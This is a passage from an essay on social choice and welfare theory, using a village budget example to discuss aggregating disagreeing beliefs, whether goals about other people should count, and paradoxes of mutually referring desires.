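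More generally, if we pick one belief from each person's range, the group must take seriously at least one weighted average of those beliefs. Danan and colleagues had restricted the ordinary Pareto principle in the same way. Their version instead requires every belief the group takes seriously to be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. If both principles hold and all members have the same range, the group must adopt exactly that range. Kurata and Nakamura also prove that principles based on Billot and Qu's exchange of beliefs have the same consequences.

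*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers the reverse case, in which people agree on the probabilities but are unsure how much they want each outcome, so each person has several possible utility functions. The modest-sounding principle then no longer forces the group to ignore anyone. For every choice of one utility function per person, the group must take some weighted sum of them seriously. So hesitation alone doesn't prevent a group from respecting everyone's goals.

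### When everyone makes the same mistake

Agreement can mislead even if people's tastes and beliefs match. Mongin shows this with an urn of mostly black balls. Suppose 10% are white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, put it back and keep its colour to themselves. The clerk then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them.

Someone who drew a black ball will say 0.9, because the other person probably drew a black one too. Someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1. If both say 0.1, the clerk can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Ana and Ben would both bet against an even number, and a group that followed their agreement would lose the bet.

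In *Bayesian social aggregation*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem "complementary ignorance" and point out that it affects the principle that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed. The average of 0.1 and 0.1 is still 0.1, and swapping identical beliefs changes nothing. It would help if Ana and Ben told each other their answers, because each would then realise that the other had drawn a white ball.

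Another problem with averaging beliefs is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after it takes new evidence into account. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance of a wet winter at 0.8, and the chance that a wet winter would wash the road away at 0.9. A second surveyor puts them at 0.2 and 0.1. If the winter is wet and the village then averages the surveyors' updated beliefs, the chance of losing the road is 0.5. If it had averaged their original beliefs and then taken the wet winter into account, the chance would be 0.74, because the first surveyor's better weather forecast would give their view of the road more weight. Buchak (2014) and co-authors argue that a group should revise its beliefs by the same rule as a rational person, which limits how it can combine its members' beliefs.

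### Letting everyone judge for themselves

The village could instead keep the full Pareto principle and add up what each person expects by their own beliefs. The duel would then score 0.2 and beat not fighting. But whoever won, the total would be −4. The village would be choosing the duel while certain that it would rank the result below not fighting. This is hard to accept in a theory that is supposed to be about fulfilling people's goals.

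A more limited proposal is to defer to people only on choices that affect nobody else. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, shows that this fails too, because people can disagree about whom a choice affects. Mori's example, adapted to the village, has two plans for getting Dora and Grace to the hospital. Who gets there depends on which of three events happens.

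| | Chance according to Dora | Chance according to Grace | Plan F helps | Plan G helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 1/2 | 1/4 | Both | Neither |
| Second event | 1/4 | 1/4 | Only Dora | Only Grace |
| Third event | 1/4 | 1/2 | Neither | Both |

Dora believes that plan F gives her a three in four chance and plan G only one in four, while Grace has an even chance under either. So Dora thinks the choice affects only herself, and she wants plan F. Grace has different beliefs about the chances. She thinks the choice affects only herself, and she wants plan G, so the village can't defer to both.

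Mori therefore limits deference to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Under some further conditions, the group must then add up people's weighted utilities for their own outcomes and combine their beliefs separately.

### Ends first, then means

The other main approach is to combine people's ends before considering which means would achieve them. Mongin describes a school of welfare economists, including Peter Hammond, who apply the Pareto principle to outcomes but not to uncertain prospects about which people have different beliefs. They first combine everyone's utilities for the outcomes and then apply a single set of probabilities.

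For the river road, suppose more traffic would be worth 4 to Edith and −6 to Ben, while less traffic would be worth −4 to her and 6 to him. The total is −2 if traffic rises and 2 if it falls. If the chance of a rise is 0.7, according to a survey, the road's expected total is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.8, so the village shouldn't build it, even though both Edith and Ben wanted it.

Mongin complains that this school doesn't explain where the probabilities should come from. He also considers it a powerful criticism that what we treat as an outcome usually has further uncertain consequences, and so is partly a means. For example, two parents may agree that their child should see a specialist because one expects the specialist to recommend surgery and the other expects the specialist to advise against it. If the clerk enters "a visit to the specialist" as a goal they share, the result is spurious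 unanimity again.

In principle, a goal-based theory can handle this well, because the clerk can keep asking people why they want something until reaching an intrinsic goal, such as Ben's wish for a quiet walk. In practice, the clerk will sometimes stop too early, as with the parents, and will have to correct the entry when the disagreement becomes apparent.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that a bridge would end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, and sentimentalists have the opposite preferences. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the effect it likes. Mongin says an observer can't endorse both sets of reasons, and the Pareto principle offers no way to decide between them.

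This seems less troubling for a theory that adds up goals. If each group gains 5 from one effect and loses 2 from the other, each gains 3 overall, and neither will turn out to be wrong. The duellists agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about what he will get. The cynics and sentimentalists want different things, which weights and sums are meant to handle.

### Whose evidence?

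One objection is that choosing means on the best evidence replaces everyone else's judgement with the clerk's. Ana may know better than any official how often the bus gets through the snow. Someone also has to decide which evidence is best, and a clerk who dislikes roads could easily find a pessimistic forecast.

The first part of the objection is a reason to listen to Ana, but not to count her belief as a goal. What she knows about the bus is evidence, and a clerk who ignored it wouldn't be using the best available. The urn example also shows that people's combined opinions can reveal facts that none of them knows alone. But when Ana's belief is wrong, as with the closed hospital, acting on it gives her nothing she wants. Pitis notes that bargaining between people with different beliefs leads to worse results than necessary when whoever combines their goals is better informed, and suggests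 trying to bring their beliefs closer together.

This permits less interference than it may seem to. Mori mentions rules that require car passengers to wear seat belts. One passenger may refuse because they think crashes are much rarer than they are, and correcting that belief helps them get what they want. Another may know the odds and still prefer comfort. The clerk doesn't know better than that passenger how much risk they are willing to take, so evidence about crashes gives the village no reason to overrule them for their own good.

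Deciding which project would best fulfil people's goals also differs from deciding who should choose the project. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A unanimous vote may give the council the authority to build the river road without showing that the road is a good idea. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

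The clerk may still be biased, but the village can reduce that risk by publishing the forecasts and letting people challenge them. It can also check whether the decision changes across the range of forecasts. With the figures above, the river road is worth building only if the chance of more traffic is below one half. If every credible forecast falls between 0.6 and 0.8, the village can reject the road without settling on an exact number. If the forecasts run from 0.4 to 0.7, they don't settle whether to build, and a vote may be the fairest way to decide.

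## Should goals about other people count?

The village's table still leaves out Chloe, whose only goal is that Ana's goal be fulfilled. If Chloe wants this half as strongly as Ana wants care for her child, the clinic is worth 5 to Chloe, the road 3 and the park nothing.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Road | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Park | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

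The clinic now has a higher total than the park, although Chloe will never use it and Ana's child is no sicker than before. Since each of Chloe's numbers is half of Ana's, the village would get the same totals if it left Chloe out and counted Ana one and a half times. So nobody can tell from the totals whether the village has counted Chloe once or given Ana extra weight.

The rule against counting instrumental goals doesn't settle whether to count Chloe's goal either. Ana wanted the road only so the child could get care, but Chloe wants Ana's goal fulfilled for its own sake. If the child got care and nothing further came of it, Chloe would have everything she wanted. Her goal is as intrinsic as Ben's, so anyone who wants to leave it out needs another reason.

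### Love and malice

In *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get, as BLTC Research's *Preference* explains. He argued that treating people as equals means respecting only their personal preferences, because counting external ones would count some people twice. In one of his examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from their support as well as from his own preference, while theatregoers whom nobody admires have only their own preferences.

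External preferences can also be hostile. Suppose another villager, Hugo, hates Ana and wants her goal frustrated half as strongly as she wants it fulfilled. The clinic is worth −5 to him and the road −3, so he exactly cancels Chloe, and the park wins again. With three neighbours like Hugo, the clinic would score 0, as if the child's illness didn't matter.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excludes goals that come from sadism, envy or malice, such as Hugo's. He thought our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards Hugo gives us no reason to help him hurt Ana.

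That reason doesn't apply to Chloe. If the village excluded only hostile goals, she would still raise the clinic to 15, and Ben would lose his walk because Ana has a friend and he doesn't. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) writes that Harsanyi later suggested excluding all external preferences, even kind ones.

### Feeling glad for someone and caring about them

Ng illustrates the double counting with a man who cares only about his own welfare and a woman who also cares about his. Her utility is her own welfare plus half of his.

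| | His welfare | Her welfare | Total welfare | His utility | Her utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Option Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Ng thinks society should choose X. Total utility favours Y only because it counts the man's welfare one and a half times and the woman's once. Under X one person has 7 and the other 2, while under Y one has 6 and the other 2, so X is better on any rule that treats people alike and prefers more welfare to less. The woman also prefers X, by 8 to 5, so a society that chose Y would be using her kindness to justify an option she opposes.

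Ng argues that the man shouldn't count for more just because somebody cares about him and nobody cares about her, and gives the example of parents. Laws against neglect exist because some parents give their children's welfare too little weight. Such laws should make the child's welfare count as much as the parents', not more.

However, Ng would count some of the effects that people's lives have on those who love them. Suppose two people draw lots to decide which of them will die, and they differ only in that the first has no close friends while the second has many relatives who would grieve. Most of us would hope that the second person survives, because their death would cause more suffering. The relatives' grief is their own, so counting it doesn't count anybody else twice. Similarly, if Chloe would lie awake worrying about Ana's child, the village should count her lost sleep. This still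 gives an advantage to people with friends, but only to the extent that their friends would be better or worse off.

Some economists doubt that any concern for others remains once we have counted such feelings. They say a mother who makes a sacrifice for her children must be happier for having made it. Ng replies with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press a button. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so you will feel neither guilt nor pride. Most people would press B, even though they would be slightly happier with A. Ng concludes that people can care about others beyond any effect on their own happiness, and that we should not count this pure concern.

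Ng uses the double-counting argument to support counting happiness instead of preferences, but the argument doesn't justify excluding all preferences. If a woman would rather finish her book than be happy, her goal isn't about anyone else, so including it doesn't count anyone twice.

### Concern measured in money

Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, raised the problem of double counting in surveys that ask people what they would pay for a public project. Suppose the clinic is worth £300 to Ana but would cost her £400 in tax. A surveyor asks Chloe what she would pay for Ana to have a clinic, and Chloe says £150. The benefits seem to total £450, so the project passes. But Ana would be £100 worse off, and Chloe cares how Ana fares overall, so both women would reject the clinic.

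The surveyor's error was to count Chloe's concern for Ana's benefit but not for Ana's tax bill. If Chloe cares half as much as Ana about both, the total is −£100 − £50 = −£150, and the clinic fails. When a project affects only one person, consistent concern never changes the verdict, because it only enlarges the net gain or loss. This double counting can change the verdict only when someone like Ben stands to lose.

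### What people care about most

The opposite view is that the content of a goal shouldn't matter. *Preferences' Significance Does Not Depend on Their Content* (2016) argues that if a theory values fulfilling preferences, it should include preferences about other people, other times and even merely possible situations. If what matters is that people get what they want, it is hard to see why Chloe's goal should count for less because it concerns Ana.

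Excluding goals about other people would also exclude Ana's, because she wants care for her child. A clerk who applied Dworkin's distinction strictly would have to enter 0 for her in the village's table.

The clerk could instead give the child a column. If care is worth 10 to the child, the clinic regains its 10 points. Adding Ana's 10 and Chloe's 5 would raise its total to 25, all because of one child's illness. This is a good reason to leave out Ana's concern, but only once the child has full weight. Ng similarly excludes concern for people only if the group already takes full account of their welfare.

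Many goals about the wider world don't meet that condition. Suppose Edith wants the old oak by the church to survive. The oak has no goals, so it has no column, and if the clerk ignores Edith's wish, the village loses its only entry about the tree. A wish for fairness is similar. If everybody wants both ends of the village to get their share of services, each person's goal is partly about what other people get. The entries for people's own services don't include that wish, so a clerk who excludes it isn't removing a duplicate.

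Heathwood thinks it goes against the spirit of a desire theory to ignore people's wishes for their children or their favourite team. If a fan's strongest desire tonight is for the team to win, and it wins, the evening has gone well for the fan in at least that respect. But suppose, as in Parfit's example, that someone meets a stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger's illness cured. If it is cured years later, the traveller doesn't seem any better off.

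Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that getting what we want benefits us only if we want it for our own sake. A father, for example, may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. The distinction applies even to things we want as ends. If a friend's child is in danger, we may want the child to be safe as an end, whether for the child's sake, for the parent's sake or for nobody's in particular.

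On this view, Chloe's wish for Ana's sake doesn't affect Chloe's own welfare, while the fan's wish for a victory probably does affect the fan's. This seems more accurate than sorting goals by whom they are about. But Barrett is explaining what is good for people, and the test would give odd results if the clerk used it to decide which goals count. Hugo's wish that Ana fail is for his own sake, so it would count unless the village also adopted Harsanyi's exclusion. Edith's wish that the oak survive is for nobody's sake, so it wouldn't count.

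### Self-sacrifice

Critics say that if goals about other people count towards someone's welfare, nobody can ever make a sacrifice. In Overvold's example, a father who dies so that his sons can go to college gets what he most wanted. As we saw, Heathwood's list of desires avoids this result, because a longer life would have satisfied far more of them.

That reply relies on the years the father gives up, so Heathwood considers a sacrifice that lasts only an evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing but volunteers at a soup kitchen instead and stays all night. If she stays because she wants to be there more than at the disco, she may seem to get more of what she wants and sacrifice nothing.

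Heathwood replies that we have to look at the desires she would have had at the disco. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she satisfies a desire of strength 8 to be there and frustrates one of strength 5 to be dancing, for a balance of 3. At the disco she would have wanted to hear each song and to dance with the person in front of her. If those desires had a total strength of 14, and her desire to be at the soup kitchen faded to 4, her balance would have been 10. Volunteering leaves her 7 worse off, even though she prefers to volunteer. If going to the disco wouldn't have changed her desires, Heathwood thinks it is much less clear that she makes a sacrifice.

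So a theory can include goals about other people and still recognise sacrifices. But if it adds up several people's goals, the more someone loves other people, the less their own life weighs against what those people stand to gain. Suppose the father's remaining years are worth 10 to him and college is worth 2 to each of his four sons. If we ignore his concern for them, living beats dying by 10 to 8. Suppose he also values each son's education at 3, which is why he prefers to die. Including this raises the score for dying to 8 + 12 = 20, while living still scores 10. For a much less devoted father with the same years ahead of him, living would score higher.

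Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 has a similar effect. If Ben wants only a walk, the walk gets a weight of 1. If he becomes kinder and also wants care for Ana's child, half as strongly as he wants the walk, the weight of his walk falls to two thirds and the child's care gets one third.

### Deferring to people about their own lives

Mori reaches a conclusion close to Dworkin's from assumptions that don't mention double counting. The central assumption, individual sovereignty, is that when two lotteries differ only in one person's prospects, the group must rank them as that person does.

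If we treat Ana and her child as one household, care for the child counts as part of what happens to Ana.

1. Assume that people don't care how their own outcomes are linked to other people's. For example, one coin toss fulfils both Ana's and Ben's goals or neither, and another fulfils exactly one of them. Ana is indifferent between the two because her own chance is one half in both, and so is Ben's. If her ranking also fits expected utility, her utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, about her own outcomes, and an other-regarding part.
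2. The two tosses leave Ben's prospects the same, so the village must rank them as Ana does. It must therefore be indifferent too.
3. Since the village's ranking also fits expected utility and ignores such links, its utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each person's outcomes.
4. When only Ana's prospects change, only Ana's part of that sum changes, and the village must agree with her. Nothing happens to anyone else, so her concern for others plays no role. The village's part for Ana must be her self-regarding utility multiplied by a positive weight.
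5. The same is true of everyone else.

The result is

village's utility = *a* × Ana's self-regarding utility + *b* × Ben's + *c* × Chloe's

Chloe doesn't care what happens to herself, so her self-regarding utility is the same whatever the village builds. With equal weights, the park wins by 12 to 10, as it did before she was added to the table. Even in choices that affect everybody, concern for others counts only through the weights. This is surprising, because sovereignty applies only to choices that affect one person.

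The theorem needs situations in which one person's outcome can change while everyone else's stays the same. Mori gives the example of three people and three houses. Nobody can move unless somebody else moves too, so sovereignty never applies. If one of them is less happy in the second house than in the first, we can't tell from their ranking whether they dislike the second house or mind who lives in the first. With a fourth, empty house, people can move one at a time and the theorem holds again.

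If the clinic and the park were the only possible outcomes, the village would have the same problem, since switching between them always affects both Ana and Ben. Building nothing plays the same role as the empty house. Compared with building nothing, the clinic affects only Ana and the park affects only Ben.

### Letting concern set the weights

The theorem doesn't say how large the weights should be. Mori suggests basing them on people's concern for one another, which gives Chloe's opinion of Ana a new use. Assume that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and that when they do, they accept each person's own ranking of that person's outcomes. Everyone then has a rate at which they would trade a gain for Ana against a gain for Ben. Mori imposes three more conditions:

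- When a choice affects only some people, the group considers only how everybody ranks outcomes for those people.
- If everyone has the same ranking of all the lotteries, the group adopts it.
- It makes no difference who holds which views.

With three or more people, only one rule meets these conditions. It sets the group's rate between two people to the geometric mean of everybody's rates, found by multiplying the *n* rates together and taking the *n*th root.

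Suppose Ana treats one of her points as worth eight of Ben's, while Ben treats one of Ana's points as worth an eighth of one of his. Chloe now cares a little about Ben too, and she treats one of Ana's points as worth eight of Ben's. The village's rate is the cube root of 8 × 1/8 × 8, or 2 of Ben's points for each of Ana's. Measured in Ben's points, the clinic scores 20, the road 15 and the park 12. If Chloe had cared equally about a point for either of them, the rate would have been 1 and the park would have won, so her concern decides the outcome even though it has no column of its own.

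An ordinary average would give inconsistent rates. Averaging 8, 1/8 and 8 makes one of Ana's points worth about 5.4 of Ben's. But from Ben's side the rates are 1/8, 8 and 1/8, and averaging those makes one of his points worth 2.75 of hers. The geometric mean is consistent, because it makes one of Ana's points worth 2 of Ben's and one of his worth 1/2 of hers. It also works in whatever units the clerk uses. If the clerk multiplies Ana's numbers by 10, everyone's rate falls to a tenth, and so does the village's.

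This method limits the advantage of being popular. In a simple sum, each friend like Chloe adds half to Ana's weight, so with a hundred of them she would count 51 times. A geometric mean is never more extreme than the most extreme rate that somebody holds.

Mori acknowledges that prejudice remains a serious problem. If people care less about neighbours of a certain race or class, the group will too, and people with large families will still tend to count for more. In a small group, one person's strong prejudice can do a lot of damage. If one of three villagers treated Ana's points as worth a millionth of Ben's instead of equal to them, her weight relative to his would fall to a hundredth of what it was. Mori suggests that if real legislatures work roughly like this, we have a reason to protect people through courts and constitutions that respond less directly to what voters want.

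### A plan that everyone wants

Mori's rule can reject a plan that everybody prefers. In one of Mori's numerical examples, with villagers' names added here, Dora cares equally about herself, Edith and Grace. Edith and Grace each care about Dora as much as about themselves, but only an eighth as much about each other. The geometric means give Dora a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 1/2 each.

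Now consider a plan that costs Dora 17 and gives Edith and Grace 16 each.

| | Calculation | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | −17 + 16 + 16 | 15 |
| Edith | −17 + 16 + 2 | 1 |
| Grace | −17 + 2 + 16 | 1 |
| The group | −17 + 8 + 8 | −1 |

All three want the plan, Dora most of all, but the group ranks it below doing nothing. With equal weights, the group would have ranked it above doing nothing, but equal weights fail in other cases. Suppose, for example, that Dora would gladly give up 17 units of utility so that Edith could gain 16. Both women would prefer the gift, but it lowers the equally weighted sum of their self-regarding utilities by 1.

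In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that deferring to each person about their own affairs can conflict with the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. His example involves two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the less inhibited second man enjoy it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If we defer to each man about his own reading, it is better for the second man to read the book than for nobody to, and better for nobody to read it than for the prude to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the second man, so following the Pareto principle as well would make the group's ranking circular.

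Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle. In their model, each person's utility has one part for their own consumption and another for how consumption is distributed across society. They show that if the group's ranking respects everyone's full utilities, it must closely match people's ethical views. For example, people's dislike of inequality among strangers sets narrow limits on how much weight the group's ranking can give to inequality. As Mori puts it, what people want for themselves has almost no influence on the result.

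For example, suppose 1,001 people each care about every other person a hundredth as much as they care about themselves. If Ben gains 1, his own goals add 1 to the total and the other people's goals add 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. With a million other people, their goals would add 10,000. The effect is weaker if each person has a fixed amount of concern and spreads it more thinly as the population grows.

If people think they know what is good for others, the group must be paternalistic too. Eden and Piacquadio present this as a new rationale for paternalism. Suppose swimming alone in the river is worth 10 to Ben, and each of 1,000 neighbours prefers, with a strength of 0.02, that he didn't swim, for his own good. The sum is 10 − 20 = −10, so the village should stop him even though his swimming affects nobody else. Under Mori's sovereignty condition, the village has to rank his swimming as he does.

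Each side therefore gives up something that most of us would like to keep. Mori gives up the Pareto principle, which says that the group should prefer what everyone prefers. Eden and Piacquadio, like anyone who simply adds Chloe's points to Ana's, give up the principle that people should have the final say about matters that affect only themselves.

For the village's budget, it seems better to leave out Chloe's pure concern, provided that Ana's child gets full weight and Chloe's own worry and relief still count. The clinic may well be the right choice, since we have seen evidence that care matters more to Ana than a walk does to Ben. But that evidence would be just as strong, and Ana's child just as ill, if Ana had no friends. If the village chose the clinic only because of Chloe's concern, it would have to choose the park if she moved away.

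The Pareto principle is easier to give up here if ranking an act low doesn't mean forbidding it. The village can rank Dora's gift to Edith below keeping the money and still leave her free to make it. Excluding concern for others is harder to defend when people have no other goals. If two people care only about whether each other's goals are fulfilled, excluding that concern leaves no goals to count for either of them.

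## What if people's only goals are that each other's goals be fulfilled?

Suppose Ana's child recovers, and Ana now wants only that Chloe's goal be fulfilled. Chloe still wants only that Ana's goal be fulfilled. The clerk can tell whether Ben's goal is fulfilled by checking whether he has a green place to walk. But to learn whether Ana's goal is fulfilled, the clerk has to know whether Chloe's is, which depends on whether Ana's is.

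Each woman's goal is fulfilled if and only if the other's is, so either both goals are fulfilled or both are frustrated. Both answers are consistent, and no fact about clinics, roads or parks helps us choose between them.

The sentence "This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller, raises a similar problem. We can suppose that it's true or that it's false without contradiction, and no further fact settles which it is. By contrast, the weather settles whether "It is raining" is true. Ana and Chloe's goals are like a card that has "The sentence on the other side is true" printed on both sides.

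Unlike Dora's circle of exercise, health and energy, this one consists of intrinsic goals, so the rule against counting mere means doesn't remove it. But it doesn't affect the order of the projects in the village's budget as long as the clerk treats the two goals the same way for every project. If both goals count as fulfilled whatever the village builds, every project gains the same number of points, and if both count as frustrated, no project gains any. Nothing about the projects would justify treating the goals as fulfilled under one project and frustrated under another.

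### When one of them is hostile

*The liar paradox and desire* (Pruss, 2009) describes two women, Malefa and Bonnie. Malefa's only desire is that none of Bonnie's desires be satisfied. Bonnie's only desire is that all of Malefa's desires be satisfied. All four combinations of satisfied and unsatisfied desires are contradictory.

| Malefa's goal | Bonnie's goal | Why this can't be right |
|---|---|---|
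| Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Malefa wanted Bonnie's goal to be frustrated, and it isn't |
| Fulfilled | Frustrated | Bonnie wanted Malefa's goal to be fulfilled, and it is |
| Frustrated | Fulfilled | Bonnie wanted Malefa's goal to be fulfilled, and it isn't |
| Frustrated | Frustrated | Malefa wanted Bonnie's goal to be frustrated, and it is |

This is the counterpart of the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which is false if it's true and true if it's false. We get the same result by changing one side of the card to "The sentence on the other side is false".

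If Bonnie hated Malefa too, the contradiction would disappear. One of them would have her goal fulfilled and the other wouldn't, though nothing would determine which. In longer circles, where each person's only goal is about whether the next person's goal is fulfilled, there is no consistent answer if the number of hostile goals is odd, and there are two if it's even.

According to Pruss, the paradox assumes that the two women can have these desires, that a desire is satisfied exactly when what the person wants is the case, and that classical logic is correct. Nobody has only one desire, but the paradox still arises if Malefa's strongest desire is that Bonnie's strongest desire not be satisfied, and Bonnie's strongest desire is that Malefa's strongest desire be satisfied.

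### Wanting to be badly off

One person is enough to produce the paradox if welfare consists of getting what we want. *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley, 2007) describes a man called Epimenides who has just two desires. He wants an apple, with a strength of 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants his life to go badly, with a strength of 10.

If his second desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 5 = 5, so his life is going well and the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 5 = −15, so his life is going badly, as he wanted, and the desire is satisfied.

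Some philosophers hope to avoid this by ignoring desires about one's whole life. Bradley replies with the example of a man who lives for only two days. On Tuesday all he wants is that his life not go well on Wednesday, and on Wednesday all he wants is that it went well on Tuesday. Neither desire is about his whole life, but his Tuesday self is related to his Wednesday self in the same way that Malefa is related to Bonnie.

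Ignoring desires about desires doesn't help either, because a smoker may want to be rid of her craving, and a desire theorist should say that she benefits when it goes. Excluding unworthy desires looks more promising, but Bradley doubts that wanting to be badly off is always unworthy. Someone who has done terrible things might want his life to go badly because he thinks justice requires it, and we might admire him for that. Even if we don't count this desire because it is only a means to justice, his desire for justice is satisfied only if his life goes badly, so the contradiction returns.

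Heathwood, whose reply Bradley discusses, denies that this is a special problem for desire theories of welfare. Someone might want more of his desires to be frustrated than satisfied, and that leads to the same contradiction whatever welfare is. A solution to this more basic paradox should solve the other one too. Bradley answers that if we solve it by saying that nobody can have the basic desire in such circumstances, a desire theorist must also say that Epimenides can't want his life to go badly. Hedonists, who think welfare consists of pleasure, see nothing strange in his wish. Bradley finds similar trouble in views on which achievements or true beliefs make a life better, and Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, finds it in many theories that base well-being on a person's own attitudes.

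Heathwood's reply works better for goal-based ethics than for theories of welfare. A goal-based theory can leave open whether Epimenides benefits from getting what he wants, as it can with Overvold's father, so Epimenides' wish needn't lead to a contradiction. But this doesn't help with Malefa and Bonnie. Their goals are about fulfilment itself, so any theory that counts fulfilled goals has to address them.

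### Can anyone have such goals?

The quickest answer is that Malefa and Bonnie can't both have these goals, because supposing that they do leads to a contradiction. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, gives a better argument for this kind of answer. On one account, to want something is roughly to be disposed to bring it about, so each desire divides the ways the world could be into wanted and unwanted ones. If someone claims to want this very desire to be frustrated, no consistent division is possible. He may mistakenly believe that he has the desire, perhaps because he paid a hypnotist to implant it.

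Skow considers this the best argument that such desires are impossible, but rejects it. Suppose a man wants to be badly off, with a strength of 10, and is eating salty peanuts, which he wants with a strength of 20. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, so his desire to be badly off is frustrated and there is no contradiction. As he eats, he gradually loses interest in the peanuts. Once his desire for them falls below 10, the contradiction appears, so if such desires are impossible, he must suddenly stop wanting to be badly off. But he would insist that only his desire for peanuts had changed.

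We can make the same point about Malefa, who wants all of Bonnie's goals to be frustrated. Suppose Bonnie also wants the park. If the village builds it, one of Bonnie's goals is fulfilled, so Malefa's goal is frustrated, and so is Bonnie's wish that Malefa get what she wants. This is consistent, but if the village doesn't build the park, the paradox returns. So if paradoxical goals are impossible, whether Malefa can have her goal depends on how the village spends its money. That is hard to believe, since Malefa could hate Bonnie just as much before the council met.

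Pruss considers a more radical way to deny that Malefa has her desire. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that a tyrant who has his enemies killed doesn't really want them dead, because what he really wants is happiness. If Socrates is right, Malefa may not really want Bonnie's desires to be frustrated. Pruss is uncomfortable about using a paradox to support such a substantial claim. Socrates' view would also mean that Hugo, who hates Ana, doesn't really want her goal frustrated, and most of his neighbours would disagree.

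Perhaps the two women have their desires, but these are neither satisfied nor frustrated. In the comments on the essay, Heath White suggests that paradoxical desires have no content. If someone you trust tells you that toves are slithy, you might come to "want" toves to be slithy, although there is nothing for you to want. Another commenter, Martin Cooke, objects that if Bonnie's desire isn't satisfied, Malefa seems to have what she wanted. Pruss replies that only one of the two desires has to lack content. If it's Malefa's, then Bonnie has an ordinary desire that isn't satisfied.

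White's suggestion would let the clerk enter 0 for both women. But Cooke's objection is good. If we say that Malefa's goal has no content, we have to explain why it would have had some if the village had built Bonnie's park.

### Fulfilment by degrees

Skow keeps the troublesome desires but drops the assumption that a desire is either completely satisfied or not satisfied at all. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 may have got most of what they wanted. We can write the degree of satisfaction as a number from −1 (complete frustration) to 1 (complete satisfaction). A desire's contribution to welfare is then its strength multiplied by that degree.

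To apply this to Epimenides, suppose welfare can't rise above 40 or fall below −40. His wish to be badly off is satisfied to degree 1 at −40, 0 at 0 and −1 at 40, changing linearly in between. A welfare of −4 is then consistent. At that level he is slightly badly off, so his wish is satisfied to degree 4/40 = 0.1 and contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1, and −5 + 1 = −4.

Neither the limits nor the straight line is essential. The higher we imagine his welfare to be, the less satisfied his wish to be badly off must be, and the lower the total of his satisfied and frustrated desires must be. If the total falls smoothly, it equals his imagined welfare at some point. This implies that nobody can have a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied when their welfare is just below zero and not satisfied at all when it is above zero. Skow accepts this because he doubts that we can tell by reflection whether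 our desires have such sharp boundaries.

Allowing degrees of fulfillment also helps in the case of Malefa and Bonnie. Suppose Bonnie's goal is fulfilled to the same degree as Malefa's, and Malefa's is fulfilled to the opposite degree from Bonnie's. Then both degrees must be 0, because 0 is the only number that equals its own opposite.

They make things worse for Ana and Chloe, though. If each woman's goal is fulfilled to the same degree as the other's, both could be at 1, −1 or any number in between, so there are now infinitely many possible answers instead of two. Skow considers the similar case of someone whose only desire is to be well off. Setting both this person's welfare and the satisfaction of the desire at zero is consistent, but other answers may be consistent too. Skow thinks there may be no fact about how well off this person is. But he points out that anyone who combines the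 desire theory with a standard form of consequentialism needs a definite figure to say how good the outcome is.

### Caring about someone by a share

So far Ana has cared about Chloe's goal completely or not at all. Most people care about others to some extent and have other goals as well. Suppose Ana's child falls ill again, so that the clinic is once more worth 10 to her in itself. She also cares half as much about Chloe's utility as about her own goals, and Chloe, who still has no other goals, cares half as much about Ana's. If the village builds the clinic,

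Ana's utility = 10 + 0.5 × Chloe's utility

Chloe's utility = 0 + 0.5 × Ana's utility

The 10 and the 0 are the personal parts of their utilities, and each 0.5 is the weight that one woman gives to the other's utility. Replacing Chloe's utility in the first equation with half of Ana's gives Ana's utility = 10 + 0.25 × Ana's utility. So Ana's utility is 10/0.75, or about 13.3, and Chloe's is about 6.7.

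We can also reach these figures step by step. The care gives Ana 10, which gives Chloe 5. Chloe's gain then gives Ana another 2.5, which gives Chloe another 1.25, and so on. Each round adds a quarter as much as the last, so Ana's total approaches 13.3 and Chloe's approaches 6.7. By the same calculation, the road is worth 8 to Ana and 4 to Chloe, and the park is worth nothing to either.

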